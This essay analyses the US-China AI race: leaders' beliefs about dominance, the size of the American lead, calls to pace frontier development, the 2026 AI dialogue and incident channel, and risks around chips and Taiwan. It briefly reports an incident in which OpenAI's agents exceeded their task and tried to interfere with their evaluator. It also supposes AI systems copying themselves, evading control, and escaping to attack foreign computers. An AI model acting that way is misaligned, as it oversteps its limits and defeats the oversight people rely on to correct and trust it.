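The United States and China are partly in this position. They compete hard over AI, neither trusts the other to slow down, and neither has promised to. But the most dangerous form of the problem also depends on governments believing that the winner will dominate the loser permanently. American leaders often talk as if they believe this. Most of the public evidence suggests that China's leaders care more about using AI throughout their economy.

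### Do their leaders think the winner will dominate?

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) quotes President Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins". The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, describes a race for global dominance in AI. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first.

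These statements don't prove that the US government expects a decisive strategic advantage. The Action Plan is mostly about setting standards and gaining economic and military benefits, which a country could do without subjugating anyone. The government's closest equivalent to a Manhattan Project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. Private companies are doing most of the work on AGI itself.

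Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and now calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI. When the White House announces a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, it means talks about AI in general. A Chinese analyst who took the name literally might think Washington was already planning for AI far beyond human ability.

China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, and AI is central to the plan. But much of Chinese policy is about getting people and businesses to use AI. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2026, President Xi Jinping urged governments to encourage the use of AI to upgrade their industries, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*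 (2026). Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

China's five-year plan may not reveal whether the government is trying to build superintelligence, because a government would not describe a secret programme in one. Some Chinese companies openly want to build superintelligence, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called it the ultimate goal. China needs chips, power stations and data centres whether it wants to automate factories or build superintelligence, so American officials can't easily tell the two aims apart by watching what it builds.

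Chinese commentators are suspicious of American motives too. According to Asia Times (2026), they think Washington wanted talks on AI because it feared that Beijing was gaining an advantage, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They also expect Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI.

A race can begin even if only one government believes that winning would bring dominance, because the other may have to respond. But China would have much less reason to launch a preventive attack on American AI projects if its leaders thought that falling behind would mean losing some export markets rather than their independence. Rendall and colleagues warn that the United States could provoke the race it fears, and a crash American programme would be one of the clearest ways to convince Beijing that much more than export markets was at stake.

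### How far ahead is the United States?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses benchmark scores to compare models that anyone can download with the best models available to the public. By this measure, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind the leaders on 3 December 2026. The best downloadable American model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

The gap looks wider in some fields. In October the research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that downloadable models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, which matters more than most skills in a conflict between states. If the length of task AI can complete doubled every four months, roughly the pace METR reported in November 2026, a model three months behind the leader could manage tasks about 60% as long, and a model seven months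 behind could manage tasks about 30% as long.

Neither estimate directly compares the two countries, and both leave out unreleased models. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 2026) reports that the two American companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, so the American lead could be longer than three months. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, so outsiders cannot simply add a few months to the estimate.

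The United States has a much larger lead in computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in a sample of 500 AI supercomputers, while China had about 15%. The sample covers only part of the world's total and is more than a year old. If the difference is still close to that large, American companies could run many more copies of an AI researcher than Chinese companies could, even if both countries had equally good models.

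Washington is trying to preserve this lead. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on licences for advanced American chips, covering data-centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. According to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), the rule aims to stop China and other rivals from using American-designed chips in other countries. Chinese commentators described earlier curbs in similar terms and predicted that more would only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient.

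A small gap between American and Chinese models can make the race less intense, because China has less reason to fear American dominance if its companies are only a few months behind and keep catching up. If they catch up partly by copying American models, a slowdown in the United States would slow them down too.

But a small gap can also make the leader afraid to pause, since it could lose its whole lead during three months of testing a dangerous model. The country behind may think one more push would put it ahead.

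The United States could offer to sell China more chips in return for restraint, but the chips would strengthen China's AI industry. Finland faced a similar problem in 1939, when the islands Stalin demanded would have left him better placed to demand more. China could not be sure that the United States would keep selling chips once China had slowed its own programme.

### Do both governments see a shared danger?

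Many people who build AI in the United States think it is moving too fast. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call.

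Amodei wanted action inside companies, then among companies and governments, and finally worldwide, including China. Wagman considers the last step by far the hardest and thinks it may determine whether the other two can work. Neither the United States nor China has much reason to hold back if it suspects the other is continuing in secret.

In November Amodei (2026) proposed American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require developers of the most advanced AI to assess risks, accept outside testing and let independent evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block dangerous training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under the plan developers would wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

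That waiting period is almost as long as the three-month gap that Raschka measured. Developers could do other work while they waited, so a 90-day wait would delay progress by less than 90 days. But if AI did most of the research and each new generation brought another wait, the delays could add up to more than the American lead. The plan is therefore much easier to accept if China adopts a similar rule, or if American companies are further ahead than their public models suggest.

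David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests, for example by supporting rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. Wagman agrees it is fair to ask whether the leading companies' safety concerns also help them commercially, but thinks recent events make the concerns much harder to dismiss. These include the resignation of a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and an incident in which OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. The companies could have the motives Sacks describes and still be right about the danger.

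Trump is less worried than the people running the companies. At the November summit in Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that needed careful management. He added, "we oppose any form of robust regulation". *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity.

Xi sounds more cautious. He told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). He may be sincere, but a government that was behind and wanted its rival to slow down would say the same.

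The two governments may also see different dangers in AI. Lonergan points out that Beijing sees it as a risk to the rule of the Communist Party as well as to international security. A chatbot that spread uncensored political ideas would alarm Beijing but not Washington. Wagman expects little agreement on surveillance, censorship or military use, and would limit a pact to disasters that neither country wants, such as AI systems copying themselves and evading control, or helping someone make a biological weapon.

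In the earlier model of the race, both states raced if either one thought the danger was low. Trump's public statements suggest that the less worried state today is probably the one in the lead. Restraint is especially hard when the leader doubts the danger, because a laggard that slowed down alone would have to accept both the danger and permanent second place.

### What have Trump and Xi agreed?

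They have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. They have not agreed to limit it.

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Officials held the first talks in September as part of the eighth round of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) gives the Chinese commerce ministry's account. American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to make the relationship between the two leading AI powers more transparent.

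Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results, including a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The White House announced the dialogue and the channel in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' wording side by side. The versions are almost the same, except that the American one uses Trump's term "SI" and the Chinese one still uses "AI".

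Important details about the channel are missing. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it and what each government would have to tell the other. In mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

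Bessent has described a more ambitious agenda. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that their dialogue should also prevent misunderstandings. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

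Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but accounts differ on what they agreed about AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Xinhua's account mentions no guardrails. It records Xi's call for more communication and a general agreement to draw up a plan for "strategic stability" between the two countries. Even if the leaders did agree on guardrails, nobody has explained what the guardrails would forbid.

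The United States issued its chip rule only days before the meeting. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts' warnings that the new restrictions could strain the fragile détente. The two governments' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, although BigGo Finance reports that they agreed to maintain it.

Britain wants more countries to join the discussion. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" when it leads the G20 group of major economies in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

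The United States and China both belong to the G20, and Xi already uses language about human control similar to that of the proposed G20 compact. The compact's section on disclosure could extend the idea behind the US-China incident channel to other countries. Independent checks would be harder to agree on because Trump opposes robust regulation and both governments fear espionage. Declarations by G20 leaders don't bind their countries, so the compact would be much weaker than an arms control treaty.

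### Can talks help if neither side trusts the other?

Lonergan argues that the dialogue and the incident channel should be seen as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. They don't slow AI development, change the balance of power or include any way to verify or enforce a promise. The United States and the Soviet Union used similar measures during the Cold War, such as the hotline they set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages could travel between their leaders.

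An incident channel could be valuable if AI agents escaped from a company and attacked computers abroad. Suppose the victim thinks its rival is equally likely to have attacked on purpose or lost control of its AI. Suppose also that a state that had lost control would send a warning 80% of the time, while a deliberate attacker would send a false one only 20% of the time, because warnings help the victim defend itself. A warning would then lower the victim's estimate of the probability that the attack was deliberate from 50% to 20%.

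Silence would raise that estimate to 80%. A government could therefore look guilty because its officials were too embarrassed to send a warning or didn't know what counted as an incident. If states that had lost control sent warnings only 30% of the time, a warning would lower the estimate only to 40%. The two governments need clear rules about when to use the channel, but they have not yet published any.

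In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to the American defence secretary. A new channel for crisis calls won't help if leaders think refusing to answer is a useful way to show anger.

Talks can bring other benefits, even between rivals. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports former American officials' view that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. That is a good reason for the United States to attend, but it could make Beijing more guarded about what it says.

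Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) argues that the two countries can cooperate on safety without slowing down or sharing their best models. Both would gain from containing AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through other countries and shared software. But a company or state that reports a failure bears the burden alone and may reveal a weakness to attackers, while everyone else benefits from the warning. Each therefore has a reason to keep quiet and hope that others report.

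Sceptics can point to what the talks leave out. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* describes the trade arrangements from the May summit as a way to manage the relationship, not settle it. The new Board of Trade covers "non-sensitive goods", which excludes AI, advanced chips, military technology and Taiwan. The September agreement brought AI into the talks but did not address who should slow down.

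Agreements that rest on two leaders' friendship may not last either. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump's term ends in January 2029, and neither president can bind his successor. The Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and hawks there are renewing their push for stricter controls on exports to China.

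There is therefore a strong case for modest talks, even though they would not solve the commitment problem. They could prevent a war that neither side wants by correcting a mistake about who caused an incident. They could also help the two governments agree on limits later. For example, if both used the same tests for dangerous abilities, they could more easily agree on the warning signs that Wagman proposes. Each would still need a way to check that the other had reported its results honestly.

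### Companies, chip makers and Taiwan

Companies can make it harder for a government to keep a promise. Business Standard reports that Jensen Huang, who led the chip maker Nvidia, had an outsized influence on White House policy on China and AI. He resigned in November 2026 during a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, and his departure has strengthened those in Congress who want tighter export controls. If one executive's influence can change American chip policy, Beijing has little reason to expect that policy to last for years.

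Companies can also undermine restraint by publishing models that anyone can download, since no government can recall a model once it is published. An agreement between the United States and China would have to cover what their companies release. Otherwise, a third country could build on a published model even if both governments obeyed every limit on their own projects.

Both countries also depend on foreign suppliers. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's most advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print their finest features, and South Korean companies make much of the fast memory that AI chips need. These suppliers could help enforce a limit on AI chips, because neither superpower can yet replace all of them. But a limit could also cost them a lot of revenue.

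Taiwan is the most dangerous part of this supply chain because China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the United States should "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and Trump said the United States did not support Taiwanese independence. A war over Taiwan could start for reasons unrelated to AI, but AI could be an additional reason.

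Suppose American companies receive 100 new AI chips for every 20 that go to Chinese companies, and that Taiwan makes 90% of the American chips but only 20% of the Chinese ones, because export controls have forced China to rely on its own factories. If a blockade or war stopped production in Taiwan, American companies would get 10 new chips and Chinese companies would get 16. A Chinese government that feared American dominance could see a crisis over Taiwan as a way to stop the United States from pulling further ahead. China would lose even less by cutting off the supply if the export controls worked better.

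These numbers are invented, and they leave out the chips that American companies already have. They also leave out the harm a war would do to China, which could include devastating its trade and drawing in the United States. War would be an extremely risky way to slow a rival's AI programme, and China's leaders would probably consider it only if they expected to lose far more by waiting.

TSMC has begun making advanced AI chips in Arizona. More production there would reduce what China could gain by cutting off Taiwan. But it could also weaken one American reason to defend the island, and so make Washington's support less credible.
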